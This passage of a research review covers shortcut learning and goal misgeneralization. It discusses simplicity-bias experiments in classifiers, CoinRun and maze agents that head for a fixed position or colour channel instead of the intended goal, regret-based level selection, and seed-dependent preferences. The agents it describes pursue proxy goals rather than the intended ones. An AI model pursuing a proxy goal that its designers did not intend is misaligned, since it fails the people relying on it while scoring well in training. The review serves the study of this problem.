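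*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) gives clearer evidence that removing one cue can make a network learn others it had ignored. In the paper's artificial datasets, every feature predicts the label perfectly, but some need more complicated rules. One threshold on the simple feature separates the two classes, while on each complex feature the classes alternate in five bands, so a classifier needs several thresholds.

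Networks trained on one simple feature and many complex ones used only the simple one. Performance fell to chance when the simple feature's values were shuffled among the test examples, but the networks' output scores stayed essentially unchanged when all the complex features were shuffled, even when there were 249 of them. When the researchers removed the simple feature and trained on the same number of examples, the networks reached 100% accuracy using the complex features.

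Lost support cannot explain this result. If the complex features had carried appreciable weight before, shuffling them would have changed the scores. Their influence grew from almost nothing to enough for perfect classification.

The simple feature had this effect even when it was less reliable. In another dataset it could predict only 95% of the labels, while each complex feature predicted all of them. The networks still relied on the simple feature and scored about 95% on test data, compared with 100% when trained without it. With the simple feature present, they got between 98% and 99.9% of the training examples right, so they had apparently memorized many of the exceptions, leaving little error from which to learn the better features.

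The same thing happened with images that stacked a handwritten digit on a photograph of a car or a truck. Several standard image networks used only the digit, although one of them could reach 95.4% accuracy from the photographs alone.

The complex features in these experiments were all equally good, so no experiment set a core feature against a remaining proxy. The experiments also deleted the simple feature, whereas a designer who randomizes a cue leaves it visible. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) note that the early demonstrations relied on partly artificial data because nobody had a general, rigorous definition of a feature. They provide one, but only for networks with a single hidden layer.

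### Which cue a network learns next

When several cues remain after randomization, the untrained network offers a clue to which one it will use. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, tested how well a linear classifier could read an object's colour, shape and texture from the upper layers of an untrained image network. Colour was the easiest to read, then shape, then texture. After they trained networks on images where two of these features predicted the label equally well, colour was easier to read than shape, and shape was easier to read than texture. The less readable feature was sometimes harder to read than before training.

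They also varied how reliable an easy cue was, using strings of zeros and ones instead of images. A difficult cue, which the network could detect only by combining inputs nonlinearly, was right 90% of the time. To measure reliance on either cue, they made the other uninformative at test. When the easy cue was little better than chance, the network relied on the difficult one. As the easy cue improved, reliance on the difficult cue fell, and by the time the easy cue was right 80% of the time, the network already favoured it. This is close to a direct test of partial randomization, because making the easy cue less reliable increased the measured reliance on the difficult one. The experiment was small, with 256 training examples and five runs per condition.

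Hermann and colleagues also worked out how a cue's reliability trades off against its availability. For a network with one hidden layer, they derive an approximate condition for relying more on feature 1 than on feature 2:

a₁μ₁ > a₂μ₂.

Here, a is how strongly the input amplifies the feature, and μ increases with the feature's reliability. A feature that is right 90% of the time has a μ of 1.28, and one that is right 80% of the time has a μ of 0.84. The less reliable feature therefore dominates once the input amplifies it about 1.5 times as much as the other. The condition gives only the direction of the bias. Near that point the bias may be very slight, because the two features first differ in the ninth derivative of the sensitivity measure.

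Designers can also weaken a cue by making it less available. Hermann and colleagues found that image networks were better at recognizing birds in photographs with misleading backgrounds when the background was smaller, had patches missing or lacked colour.

In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) trained three kinds of network on simple drawings in which colour, size, shape and orientation all predicted the label perfectly, then tested them on drawings where the cues disagreed. All three followed colour almost exclusively. One, a convolutional network, also relied to a lesser degree on size, shape and orientation, in that order. When the researchers randomized colour so that it no longer predicted the label, size became the preferred cue and the order of the others stayed the same. To get the network to recognize shape, a designer would have had to randomize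 size too.

The order matched a rough estimate of each cue's complexity, based on how many parameters a network needed to learn it alone. Colour needed about 1,200, size 4,600 and shape 17,600, while even 273,000 were too few for orientation. In photographs of faces, the order was ethnicity, gender, age. But these three cues did not fully explain the networks' accuracy on faces where all the cues agreed. The networks were probably also using an unlabelled cue, so the next proxy a network follows may be one the designer has not listed.

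Scimeca and colleagues establish an order of preference, but they don't show that reliance on size increased. Two of the networks scored at chance for size when colour was available, but networks that had learned size well would also score at chance if colour always outweighed it. They also found an effect of history that resembles blocking. A network that started close to a solution based on shape kept some of its reliance on shape when it trained on drawings where all the cues agreed. The further from that solution it started, the more it came to rely on colour.

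In recent experiments with image networks, Alavi used a procedure that finds and randomizes shortcuts one at a time. It found four shortcuts almost exactly in order of salience (rank correlation 0.96). However, *The Conflict Between Logic and Memory* (2026), which studies when networks acquire a rule instead of memorizing, reports a task in which removing the designated nuisance was not enough. Existing theory also offers little on how several proxies compete. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) acknowledges that data can contain more than one shortcut, but analyses a single shortcut and a single core feature with separate neurons for each, so it can't predict whether removing one shortcut would help the core feature or another shortcut.

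### Telling increased reliance from lost support

Both mechanisms can cause new errors when colour misleads, and they can operate together. The three-cue mouse might reach a fork where position and shape point to the cheese and colour points the other way. Before randomization, the score for the correct branch is 0.77 + 0.08 − 0.15, or about 0.69. After randomization, it is 0.33 − 0.67, or about −0.33.

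An experimenter can separate the two effects by making position uninformative at test without retraining the mouse. The mouse's weights are unchanged, so the score of 0.08 − 0.15, or about −0.08, reflects only the loss of position's support. Retraining with randomized position lowers the score further, to −0.33, because colour gains more strength than shape does.

To detect the difference, the experimenter has to measure how far flipping the colour moves the score while position is neutral. In this example, that movement grows from 0.31 to 1.33, whereas it would stay the same if lost support were the whole explanation. Counting errors would miss the difference, because the mouse takes the wrong branch at scores of both −0.08 and −0.33.

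In real networks, longer training on cross-entropy tends to increase confidence, which enlarges the effect of every cue. The comparison network therefore needs equally long training, with position left predictive. Comparing colour with shape does not show whether reliance on colour has grown. In the example, their ratio stayed at two to one while colour became more than four times as strong. The ratio does show whether randomization has shifted the balance towards the intended goal.

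Tests of a network's internal layers can help distinguish a cue that the network never learned from one that it learned but outweighed. In Alavi's image networks, all four shortcuts were stronger than the core feature. Covering the shortcuts and retraining only the final layer gave 19.0% accuracy on the worst group, compared with 71.3% when the whole network was trained with the shortcuts covered. If the earlier layers had represented the core feature well, a new final layer should have been able to use it. The same comparison could be run on a second proxy such as colour. Reading colour from the internal layers would not be enough to show that the network relies on it, since Hermann and Lampinen could read their easy cue even when it predicted nothing.

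## Experiments that vary the goal's position in CoinRun and maze games

The theory so far describes classifiers that receive a correct label for every input. The evidence on agents that learn by playing begins with Langosco and colleagues, who varied how often and how far the goal moved during training, first in a platform game and then in the maze.

### Moving the coin in CoinRun

In the platform game CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin, which earns 10 points and is the only source of points. Langosco and colleagues put the coin against the wall at the right-hand end of every training level. Their agent, a network with no memory of earlier screens, trained for 200 million time steps on 100,000 generated levels. When they then moved the coin to random reachable places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of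 the level.

An agent that runs right will sometimes touch the coin by accident, so the researchers estimated how often an agent would touch an invisible coin. The agent trained only with coins at the end of the level missed them less often than expected from this baseline. It may therefore have been weakly drawn to the coin all along, though its tendency to run right mostly hid this.

They also trained a series of agents with the coin placed randomly in some of the training levels. Moving it in just 2% of levels made goal misgeneralization much rarer, and moving it more often reduced it further. The large effect of so few exceptions fits the max-margin regime, where a single misleading example can in principle remove the weight on a cue.

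The reported misgeneralization rate counts agents that missed a moved coin and reached the end of the level, but not those that died on the way. The researchers measured deaths separately, on levels where the coin was typically at the end. A fall in the misgeneralization rate therefore does not necessarily mean that agents collected more coins.

Shah and colleagues found a similar improvement in their own version of the game. When they placed the coin anywhere in the rightmost 20% of each training level, the agent learned to handle coins anywhere in the level.

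### When a region replaces the corner

Limited variation worked less well in the maze. Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region in the top-right corner and increased the region's size from 1 to 16. As the region grew, the mouse did better in mazes where the cheese could be anywhere, but it kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. They found this somewhat surprising because the corner itself was by then an imperfect guide to the cheese's location.

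The corner may no longer be the relevant proxy. When the cheese can be anywhere in a region, a mouse can learn to go to that region and look for cheese there. Always going to the corner fails in some training mazes, but this rule earns full reward in all of them, just as seeking cheese anywhere would. Partial randomization can therefore replace one position proxy with a broader one.

The improvement with region size is also ambiguous. Suppose a mouse searches only the training region. It will find the cheese in about a quarter of the fully randomized mazes if the region covers a quarter of the maze, and in about half if the region covers half. Its score rises with the size of the region even though it never searches elsewhere. Testing only on mazes with the cheese outside the training region would separate this effect from progress towards the intended goal.

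The layout of the two games probably explains why a narrow range was enough in CoinRun. An agent that runs right passes close to most coins, so a habit of grabbing nearby coins is useful throughout the level. In the maze, a mouse that heads for the top right may never come near cheese in the bottom left.

### Two position proxies in one agent

In training, the coin always lay beside a wall at the right end of the level. Moving the coin separates it from the other cues there, but the wall is still to the right, so an agent that ignores the coin could have learned either to go to the wall or to keep moving right.

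Langosco and colleagues could tell these apart because their agent had two outputs, an *actor* that chooses the next move and a *critic* that estimates how much reward is still to come. During training, the critic's estimates help determine which moves the actor learns to repeat. The two share the network's image-processing layers.

They first compared the critic's estimates on 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. A map of the pixels that most affected the estimate highlighted the end wall at least as strongly as the coin, although they caution that the coin might still have some effect.

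The researchers then made the end wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times and went through it every time. In a typical episode, the critic's estimate peaked when the agent was just to the left of the wall, but the agent kept going. The actor's behaviour fitted "move right", while the critic's estimates fitted "be next to the wall".

The actor and critic can disagree because the actor doesn't use the critic's output to choose a move. In training, moving right led to both the coin and the wall. Each episode ended when the agent touched the coin, so training never penalized the agent for continuing past it.

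In CoinRun, "position" can be several cues that coincide, such as the wall and the right-hand end of the level. Randomizing the coin's place throughout the level stops both from predicting where the coin is. If a designer had noticed only the wall and removed it from some levels, "move right" would still have earned full reward.

### Choosing levels by regret

Ordinary training maximizes the average return over a fixed mix of levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show why this can leave a proxy in place even when some levels penalize it. Suppose the cheese is away from the corner in a share α of the mazes, and the mouse scores 1 for finding it and 0 for missing it. A mouse that always goes to the corner averages 1 − α. If α is 1%, that is only 0.01 less than a perfect mouse, so training that gets within 0.01 of the optimum may produce a mouse that always goes to the corner. Their theorem shows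 only that this can happen, and whether it does depends on which rule the network learns more readily.

Their alternative uses *regret*, the gap between the best achievable return in a level and the return that the policy gets:

G(π, θ) = max V(π′, θ) − V(π, θ).

Here V(π, θ) is the expected return of policy π in level θ, and the maximum is over all policies π′. Minimax-regret training looks for the policy with the smallest regret on its worst-case mix of levels. The corner-seeking mouse has a regret of 1 in the mazes with moved cheese, so an algorithm that selects levels by regret would show it only those mazes, and its shortfall would be 1 instead of 0.01. They prove that, when the policy can observe the whole level, any policy within ε of the minimax optimum is also within ε of the best return on every mix of levels.

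This approach appeals to designers who cannot list every proxy, because nobody has to name the proxy in advance. Its guarantee requires a correct reward in the levels that matter and extends only to levels the training system can produce.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested two algorithms that approximate this objective. *Prioritized level replay* samples levels from the ordinary training mix, estimates the agent's regret on each and keeps those with the highest regret in a buffer of 4,096 levels. The agent trains only on levels from the buffer. The second algorithm, ACCEL, also makes random edits to buffered levels, such as adding a wall or moving the mouse's starting point. In the main experiments, these edits could not move the cheese out of the corner, so ACCEL could make varied copies of the rare useful levels but could not create one from an ordinary level.

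Both algorithms need an estimate of the best achievable return in each level. One version uses the highest return the agent has achieved in that level. The other, called the oracle, calculates the true maximum from the maze's layout, which is feasible for small mazes but not for most real tasks.

The experiments used three tasks on grids of 13 by 13 squares:

- In Cheese in the Corner, the cheese is usually in the top-left corner.
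- In Cheese on a Dish, the cheese usually lies on a dish. The pair can be anywhere in the maze, and touching either one ends the episode.
- In Keys and Chests, the mouse needs a key to open each chest, and only chests earn reward. Most training levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, so hoarding keys costs little. Test levels have 10 keys and 3 chests.

The researchers varied the share of distinguishing levels, in which following the proxy can reduce reward, from 0.001% to 10% of the training levels. For comparison, they also trained some agents without any distinguishing levels and others only on distinguishing levels.

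| Task | Proxy | Share at which ordinary training succeeded | Regret-based training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Go to the corner | About 10% | All versions succeeded at 1%, some at lower shares |
| Cheese on a Dish | Go to the dish | About 1% | Succeeded at shares where ordinary training failed |
| Keys and Chests | Collect keys | About 10% | ACCEL succeeded with the oracle, but did worse than ordinary training without it |

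With the oracle, ACCEL was robust in all three tasks at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels tested, down to one in 100,000. When the share was below their thresholds, the ordinarily trained agents still did well on ordinary levels and scored highly by the proxy on distinguishing ones, so they had kept their skills but were following the wrong goal.

The corner task required 10%, well above the 2% that had helped so much in CoinRun. The games and training settings differ, so the gap does not show that mazes are inherently harder, but a percentage that works in one environment may not be enough in another. The result is also a reason not to rely on the max-margin prediction, since thousands of exceptions can be too few if they make up a small enough share of the training.

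Longer training helped a little. In the dish task, when 0.1% of levels were distinguishing levels, ordinary training gradually stopped failing after it was extended beyond 200 million steps. With smaller shares of these levels, even 1.5 billion steps of ordinary training did not match what most regret-based methods achieved in 200 million, although the regret-based runs took about twice as much computing time per training step.

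They also repeated the corner-region experiment, which had placed the cheese somewhere in the region in every training maze. This time they did so in only a share of the mazes and kept the cheese in the exact corner in the rest. Ordinary training did badly at every region size, even when the region was the whole maze. Region size therefore cannot have been the main obstacle here, and mazes with moved cheese were probably too rare.

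### Where regret-based training fails

Prioritized level replay can only keep levels that it has sampled, so it cannot find levels with moved cheese if the training mix contains none. ACCEL had the same limit in the main experiments. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues allowed ACCEL's edits to move the cheese, it filled its buffer with levels that distinguish the goal from the proxy and prevented goal misgeneralization, even though the original mix contained no such levels.

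In Keys and Chests, the weak point was the regret estimate. When chests are scarce, the mouse is unlikely to achieve a high return by luck, so its best return so far may be far below the best possible one. The estimated regret is then too low, and the algorithm skips levels the mouse needs to train on. Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, propose a different estimate and report that it identifies challenging levels better than earlier estimates. They aimed to improve generalization overall, so its effect on proxy goals would need to be tested separately.

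A good average score can also hide goal positions where an agent does badly. Abdel Sadek and colleagues took one maze layout, put the cheese in 122 different squares in turn, and tested one trained agent for each training setting. Agents trained with the more advanced methods did well with the cheese in more of the squares, but some still did badly when it was in certain squares.

Selecting the levels with the lowest return, instead of the highest regret, failed altogether. Those levels include unsolvable mazes, where walls seal off the cheese, and these mazes made up around 80% of the buffer for most training mixes. The mouse could learn nothing from them and did badly even on ordinary levels.

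### Asking a person which goal was meant

All these methods reward the agent for reaching the moved goal. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) withheld that reward in *CoinRun*. They first trained an agent with the coin always at the right-hand end. They then had it explore 50 levels with moved coins and recorded the first 50 time steps of each. The ACE algorithm compared these recordings with rewarded and unrewarded scenes from the original training and produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for reaching the coin. A person can choose between them by looking at one typical image for each. The agent then trained for another 100,000 steps with the coin candidate as its reward.

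On 50,000 levels with moved coins, the resulting agent collected the coin 71.7% of the time. A standard agent collected it 59.1% of the time, and a policy that moved or jumped right at random did so 55.5% of the time. Without the human choice, an agent that maximized the average of the two candidates collected the coin 65.4% of the time.

Armstrong and colleagues describe the best result as a more than fourfold improvement, meaning that the margin over the random policy grew from 3.6 to 16.2 percentage points. They acknowledge that the standard agent may have beaten that policy only by avoiding monsters and lava. They give no score for an agent that received real rewards for moved coins, so it is unclear how many of the remaining misses were due to the wrong goal and how many to the difficulty of the levels. The algorithm is proprietary, which makes the result hard to check. Fortune (2023)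 reported that Armstrong, who cofounded the company behind the algorithm, saw good progress with half as many example levels and hoped eventually to need none.

In this design, the moved coins only showed that two goals fitted the training data. They gave no reward signal against running right, and a person chose which goal was intended. The method therefore works only if the intended goal is among the candidates.

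### The coin always looked the same

These experiments give good evidence that randomizing the object's position can make agents pursue the object again. When the coin or cheese is away from its old location often enough during training, agents stop heading for that location and go to the object instead. This happened in CoinRun and in mazes, with ordinary and regret-based training.

The experiments cannot show what the agent recognizes as a coin, because they never varied the coin's appearance. As with the yellow cheese, moving the coin gives no training signal against following its colour. Selecting levels by regret does not help, since an agent that follows the colour has no regret in levels where only the coin has that colour. A person looking at ACE's two images would also have missed the difference between following the coin and following its colour, because the coin in the picture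 has its usual colour and shape.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues gave the network each grid as layers of zeros and ones instead of a picture. One layer marks the square that contains the cheese, so the cheese has no colour or shape.

The dish task comes closer to testing proxy substitution. Training randomized the cheese's location in every level, but the dish remained a second cue that usually accompanied the cheese. When levels that separated the dish from the cheese were rare enough, ordinary training produced mice that went to the dish.

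This depended on how prominent the dish was. The researchers deliberately gave the dish six input layers and the cheese only one. When each had one layer, all methods were somewhat robust even if separated levels were rare. Adding layers for the dish made ordinary training much more likely to fail. The result agrees with work on availability in image networks, where an easily detected cue could dominate a more reliable one.

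The dish task does not show that randomizing location increased reliance on the dish. That would require a comparison group trained with the cheese and dish in a fixed place. The dish is also a separate object, whereas colour is a property of the cheese. To test whether a CoinRun agent follows colour, an experimenter could train it with coins in random places, then offer it a coin in a new colour and a different object in the old colour. Langosco and colleagues ran a similar maze test using a yellow line.

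## Experiments that set colour against shape in maze agents

In a second maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues moved the goal around throughout training and then gave the agent a choice test. This design makes the experiment their clearest candidate for proxy substitution.

### A yellow line that could be anywhere

In this maze, a yellow line replaced the cheese and appeared at a random place in every training level. The agent earned 10 points for reaching it. The walls, maze size and background also varied, but the goal's colour and shape did not. The researchers then replaced the yellow line with a yellow gem and a red line, both at random places. The agent took the gem 89% of the time (n = 102, with some episodes excluded).

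*Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Koch, Langosco and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the work, describes the test with different objects. The agent trained on a yellow gem and then chose between a yellow star and a red gem. It always went for the star, except when it got stuck in a corner.

They also explain that they built this second maze to make the agent choose between two visual cues, with position favouring neither object. They suspected that agents in CoinRun and the cheese maze had learned to head for a fixed place because "move right" or "go to the corner" is such a simple rule for choosing moves. The second maze was therefore a separate demonstration of goal misgeneralization, and they did not design it to measure how randomizing the position affects an agent.

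### Objects that vanished

Ramanauskas and Şimşek tried to reproduce the result with the original code and found problems with the images. The game draws each screen at 512 by 512 pixels, then shrinks it to 64 by 64 before the agent receives it. On a grid of 25 by 25 squares, each square is then 2 or 3 pixels on a side. In a sample of 100 levels, the line disappeared about half the time and the gem about 20% of the time. The objects that remained visible covered between one and four pixels, which is hardly enough to tell a line from a gem.

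The colours did not match exactly. The gem was a slightly different yellow from the training line, and the red line had a few yellow pixels on it. Dead ends were also a problem, because in some mazes the agent could not reach one object without passing over the other.

The vanishing lines make the 89% figure weaker evidence for a colour preference, but a rough calculation suggests they don't fully explain it. If lines and gems vanish independently at the rates above, both are visible in 40% of mazes, only the gem in 40%, only the line in 10% and neither in 10%. An agent that heads for whatever it can see, with no preference between the two, would reach the gem first about 65% of the time. An agent that always prefers a visible gem would reach it first about 85% of the time, much closer to the reported 89%.

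The line also vanished during training, so the agent may have learned a way of searching for a goal it could not see, such as following the left-hand wall. Some agents that Ramanauskas and Şimşek later trained seemed to have a search method. When both objects were invisible, they needed 38 steps on average, compared with 96 for an agent moving at random.

### A thousand agents in a smaller maze

Ramanauskas and Şimşek then built a simpler version of the test. They redrew the line and the gem in pure colours, fixed the maze at 5 by 5 squares, removed the dead ends and let either test object end the episode. Training an agent now took about 40 minutes on a graphics processor instead of 40 hours, so they could train more than 1,000 agents and test them in over 10 million episodes.

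Their first agent behaved like the original one. Their companion post, *Colour versus shape goal misgeneralization in reinforcement*, reports that it reached the yellow gem before the red line 81% of the time and took 4 steps on average. By their 80% baseline, this is a full preference for the gem. A score of 20% is a full preference for the other object, and a score well above 80% suggests that the agent is avoiding something. The 81% can't be compared directly with the original agent's 89%, because agents accidentally step on the other object at a different rate in large mazes with dead ends.

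One hundred training runs differed only in the random seed, a number that determines the network's initial weights and the training levels. When offered a red line and a yellow gem, most of the resulting agents strongly preferred the gem, but several competent agents had no preference.

This result might be expected, because a network receives colour directly but has to work out shape from the arrangement of pixels. The agents' choices also depended heavily on whether the line in the test was red, green or blue, which suggests that they were not simply following yellow. Many of the same agents chose a green line over the yellow gem. With a blue line, all the agents preferred the gem, and some became much worse at finding their way.

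### Three image channels

Ramanauskas and Şimşek trace these differences to the way a computer stores colour. An image is stored as three grids of numbers, called channels, which give the amount of red, green and blue at each pixel on a scale from 0 to 255. There is no yellow channel, so a pure yellow pixel is stored as 255 in the red and green channels and 0 in the blue. The agent needs only one channel in which the yellow line stands out from the background to find it.

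The effect is easiest to see on a black background, where every channel is 0 except at objects and walls. The table shows what appears in each channel.

| Object | Red channel | Green channel | Blue channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (training goal) | Line | Line | Nothing |
| Yellow gem | Gem | Gem | Nothing |
| Red line | Line | Nothing | Nothing |
| Green line | Nothing | Line | Nothing |
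| Blue line | Nothing | Nothing | Line |

An agent that has learned to find the goal through the green channel alone cannot detect a red line, so when it has to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, it goes to the gem. An experimenter would conclude that it prefers colour to shape. If the line is green instead, it looks exactly like the training goal in the green channel, while the yellow gem has the wrong shape. The agent then goes to the line, which would lead the experimenter to the opposite conclusion. An agent that uses only the red channel should choose a red line over the gem but the gem over a green line.

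Shape still matters in this explanation. A green line and a yellow gem are equally bright in the green channel, so an agent that ignored shape would have no obvious reason to favour the line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek describe the misgeneralization as happening mostly through colour. It may be more accurate to say that the channel determines which objects the agent can detect, and shape can then affect which one it favours.

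Although yellow contains equal amounts of red and green, many agents chose the green line over the gem and few, if any, chose the red one. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suspected that the game's backgrounds caused this difference. The colours of its nine background textures are not evenly distributed among the channels, so the yellow line may have been easier to find in the green channel than in the red one.

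To test this, they trained 100 new agents on plain black backgrounds, which made the results for red and green lines much more alike. Grey backgrounds, on which a line is visible in all three channels, also removed the difference, but the agents then lost more of their competence in the tests.

They also gave the agents trained on black backgrounds a choice between a red line and a green line. About as many preferred red as preferred green. Many had no strong preference, as one would expect if they had learned to use both channels.

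If the channel explanation is right, agents that choose green lines over red ones should also choose the yellow gem over a red line, because they detect red lines poorly or not at all. Ramanauskas and Şimşek fitted a straight line to the two preferences across the 100 agents and found that an agent's choice between the two lines accounted for 56% of the variation in its choice between the gem and the red line (R² = 0.56). They called the relationship reasonably strong but less robust than they had expected.

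This regression is weaker evidence than the experiments with different line colours and backgrounds, because both tests in the regression include a red line. Anything else that made agents avoid red lines, such as a resemblance to the maze walls, would also make the two preferences correlate. In those experiments, the researchers changed what appeared in each channel, and the agents' choices changed with it.

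### Results the channels do not explain

Some agents do not fit the explanation. The agent trained with seed 8894 preferred a green line to a red line and a red line to a yellow gem. If it had used only the green channel, it would have chosen the gem over the red line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that it had learned to prefer lines and, less strongly, green.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek also trained 100 agents to find a red line on a black background. A red line appears in only one colour channel, so the agents had no choice of channel, and the researchers expected them not to misgeneralize. In tests, the agents chose between a yellow line and a red gem. A yellow line is identical to the training goal in the red channel, so the agents should have chosen it, but about half of them pursued the gem. The researchers could not explain this and left it for future work.

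The green channel may have played a part here too. It was always empty at the goal during training, but a yellow line fills it. Some of the agents trained on red lines chose a red line over a blue or green one more than 80% of the time, so they touched the other line less often than an agent would by accident. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that these agents may have perceived blue and green lines as walls. If the agents also avoided anything else containing green, they would pass up a yellow line and go to a red gem. Such an agent would be following something like "red without green", which is close to what people mean by red.

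Once position is useless, an agent may adopt a cue that the designer would not think to list, such as brightness in the green channel. Green, yellow, cyan and white objects are all bright in that channel, but pure red ones are not. A designer who wanted to prevent reliance on colour might train with lines that are randomly yellow, green or white. All three are equally bright in the green channel, so an agent could follow it throughout training without losing any reward.

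How colours map onto channels may also affect whether agents appear to follow colour or shape. Brown and Young trained maze agents on black, red and blue objects, each of which fills at most one channel, and found that shape usually influenced the agents' choices more than colour did.

### Identical training, different preferences

The companion post to the study, *Colour versus shape goal misgeneralization in reinforcement*, describes two fully competent agents from the first hundred whose training differed only in the seed. Given a green line and a yellow gem, the agent trained with seed 3016 preferred the line, while the one trained with seed 3472 preferred the gem.

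A designer could not have predicted this from the training scores, because both agents had learned to reach yellow lines. The original choice test would not have revealed much either, since most agents chose the yellow gem over a red line, and Langosco and colleagues had seen the same result with several seeds. Agents that behaved alike with the red line behaved differently with a green one, so repeating a test with new seeds is not enough if every repetition uses the same two objects.

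Machine-learning researchers call this situation underspecification. The training data fit several rules equally well, so small random differences in training can determine which rule the network learns. In these experiments, the seed changed both the initial weights and the levels, so the results do not show which of the two led an agent to favour one channel over the other.

To look for rarer behaviour, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to find a white line on a black background. White is at full strength in all three channels, which gives the agents more ways to detect it. They tested each agent with 11 pairs of objects, on 1,000 mazes per pair, and then searched the results for outliers. They found about ten, including these:

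- Agent 439 was the only one that strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly competent.
- Agents 56 and 3824 did not prefer the original white line to a yellow one, apparently because they ignored the blue channel.
- Agent 2505 had no colour preference and was highly competent in every test.
- Agent 2875 did worse than random movement when both lines were red, green or blue, but had a strong liking for purple lines.

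A strong preference like that of agent 439 is not a fluke of the test mazes, even though any search through this many results will turn up something unusual. With 1,000 mazes per test, the standard error of one agent's preference is at most 1.6 percentage points. The frequency of such preferences is much less certain, because one case among 512 agents is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 90. A designer would have to train about 1,500 agents to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one example of a behaviour that occurs once in 500 runs.

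The agents with no apparent preference are also hard to interpret. An agent that chooses each object half the time may be going to the nearer one, or its choice may depend on some detail of the maze. Dorn et al. (2023), in *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning*, trained agents in another simple environment and found that they generally pursued a mixture of possible goals, often for no explicable reason. They propose that subtle features of the environment determine which goal the agent pursues. If so, an agent could strongly prefer the gem in some mazes and the line in others, and an average over 1,000 mazes would make it look indifferent.

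It is unclear how far these findings extend beyond small mazes. Ramanauskas and Şimşek point out that real images rarely contain pure colours that occupy only one or two channels. They also suspect that their maze is too uniform for an agent to learn a meaningful concept of colour or shape, and they expect more complex agents to show a real preference between the two. Dependence on the seed may be more general. They cite 25 copies of the language model BERT that differed only in their random seeds, yet scored from about 0.2 to 0.7 on a measure of gender bias. However, that measure tests the associations a model has learned, not its goals.

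### The missing comparison group

In all these colour-and-shape tests, including those by Ramanauskas and Şimşek, who randomized the position of the line, the agents had trained with a goal that moved. Langosco and colleagues did train an agent with its goal, a piece of cheese, fixed in a corner, but they tested that agent only by moving the cheese and never gave it a choice between an object of the right colour and one of the right shape.

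The experiments therefore show which cues agents follow when position is useless, but not whether randomizing position made them rely more on colour. The 89% figure leaves open whether an agent trained with the yellow line always in one corner would have relied on the green channel just as much, as Alavi's logistic model would suggest, or much less, as the Rescorla-Wagner rule would suggest.

The missing comparison would take fairly little computing time in the small maze. An experimenter could train 100 agents with the yellow line always in the same corner and 100 with the line in random places, then give both groups the same choice tests, with the two objects equally far from the agent and from that corner. At 40 minutes each, training all 200 agents would take about 133 hours on one graphics processor, a little longer than three training runs in the original maze.

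Comparing the two groups' average preferences could still miss an increase in reliance on a colour channel. If half the agents use the red channel and half the green, the average preference between a red and a green line will be close to 50%, however strongly each agent relies on its own channel. The experimenter would have to measure reliance in each agent separately, for example by blanking the goal object in one channel at a time and recording how much less often the agent reaches it. Episodes in which an agent from the fixed-corner group ignores both objects and walks to the corner would also need a separate count.

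## Experiments on training history and distractor objects

The agents in the yellow-line experiments trained on one kind of goal throughout. A designer who finds that such an agent follows colour might train it further on goals of a different colour. Brown and Young studied agents trained in two such stages and found that the second stage often leaves the old preference in place.

### Twenty-four objects and 298 agents

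The mazes were 8 by 8 grids in which each square had a 20% chance of being a wall. The agent and the goal started in random free squares, so the goal's position was useless as a cue. Within a stage of training, the goal always had the same colour (black, red or blue) and shape (cross, plus, diamond or ring). Some agents trained on one goal and others on two goals in succession. Some training mazes also contained a distractor, a second object that was not the goal.

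For the tests, Brown and Young added the colour green and two more shapes, a circle and a hollow diamond. Four colours and six shapes make 24 objects and 276 possible pairs, and each of the 298 agents took a choice test on every pair.

They summarized each agent's choices with Elo scores, the ratings that chess federations give to players. If objects A and B have scores V_A and V_B, the probability that the agent picks A over B is

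1 / (1 + 10^(−(V_A − V_B)/400)),

so a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. Reaching neither object counts as a further competitor with a score of zero. An object with a negative score is therefore one that the agent more often ignores than pursues.

Elo scores put all the objects in a single ranking, so they cannot describe an agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. To test whether the agents' preferences were consistent with such a ranking, Brown and Young fitted each agent's scores to three quarters of its pairs and used them to predict the rest. The predictions were correct for 89.7% of the held-out pairs, excluding pairs where the agent's two choice rates differed by less than 10 percentage points.

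### Old preferences persist and hold back new ones

Shape usually influenced the agents' choices more than colour did, but this depended on the shape. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, but one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds. Black influenced choices less than any other feature. The maze walls are also black, so the colour is a poor guide to the goal, and agents trained on black goals followed shape instead.

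Preferences from the first stage of training often persisted after the second. One agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a cross of another colour. It learned to pursue crosses, but it also kept strong preferences for blue objects and for diamonds, which an agent trained only on the cross did not have. To test this more generally, Brown and Young compared agents whose first goal had a given feature with agents whose first goal had a different one. The agents valued the feature much more if their first goal had included it, even though their second goal lacked it.

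When the two goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the agent's preference for that feature, and the agent learned less about the new one. For example, an agent that trained first on a red object of another shape and then on a red cross came to value crosses much less than an agent that trained on the red cross from the start. The first agent's preference for red grew instead. The order of the goals mattered when they shared a feature, but Brown and Young saw no strong effect of order otherwise.

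This resembles blocking, in which an agent learns little about a new cue because an established one leaves little error to learn from. It is better evidence that cues compete than the earlier maze experiments provide, because it compares groups of agents with different training histories.

A designer would not notice a leftover preference by looking at the reward during training. When the goal changed, an agent's reward often dropped and then recovered quickly. Sometimes it did not drop at all, because the agent already pursued objects that had one of the new goal's features. Either way, the final reward was high whether or not the agent still pursued objects that resembled its old goal.

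### Latent policy gradients

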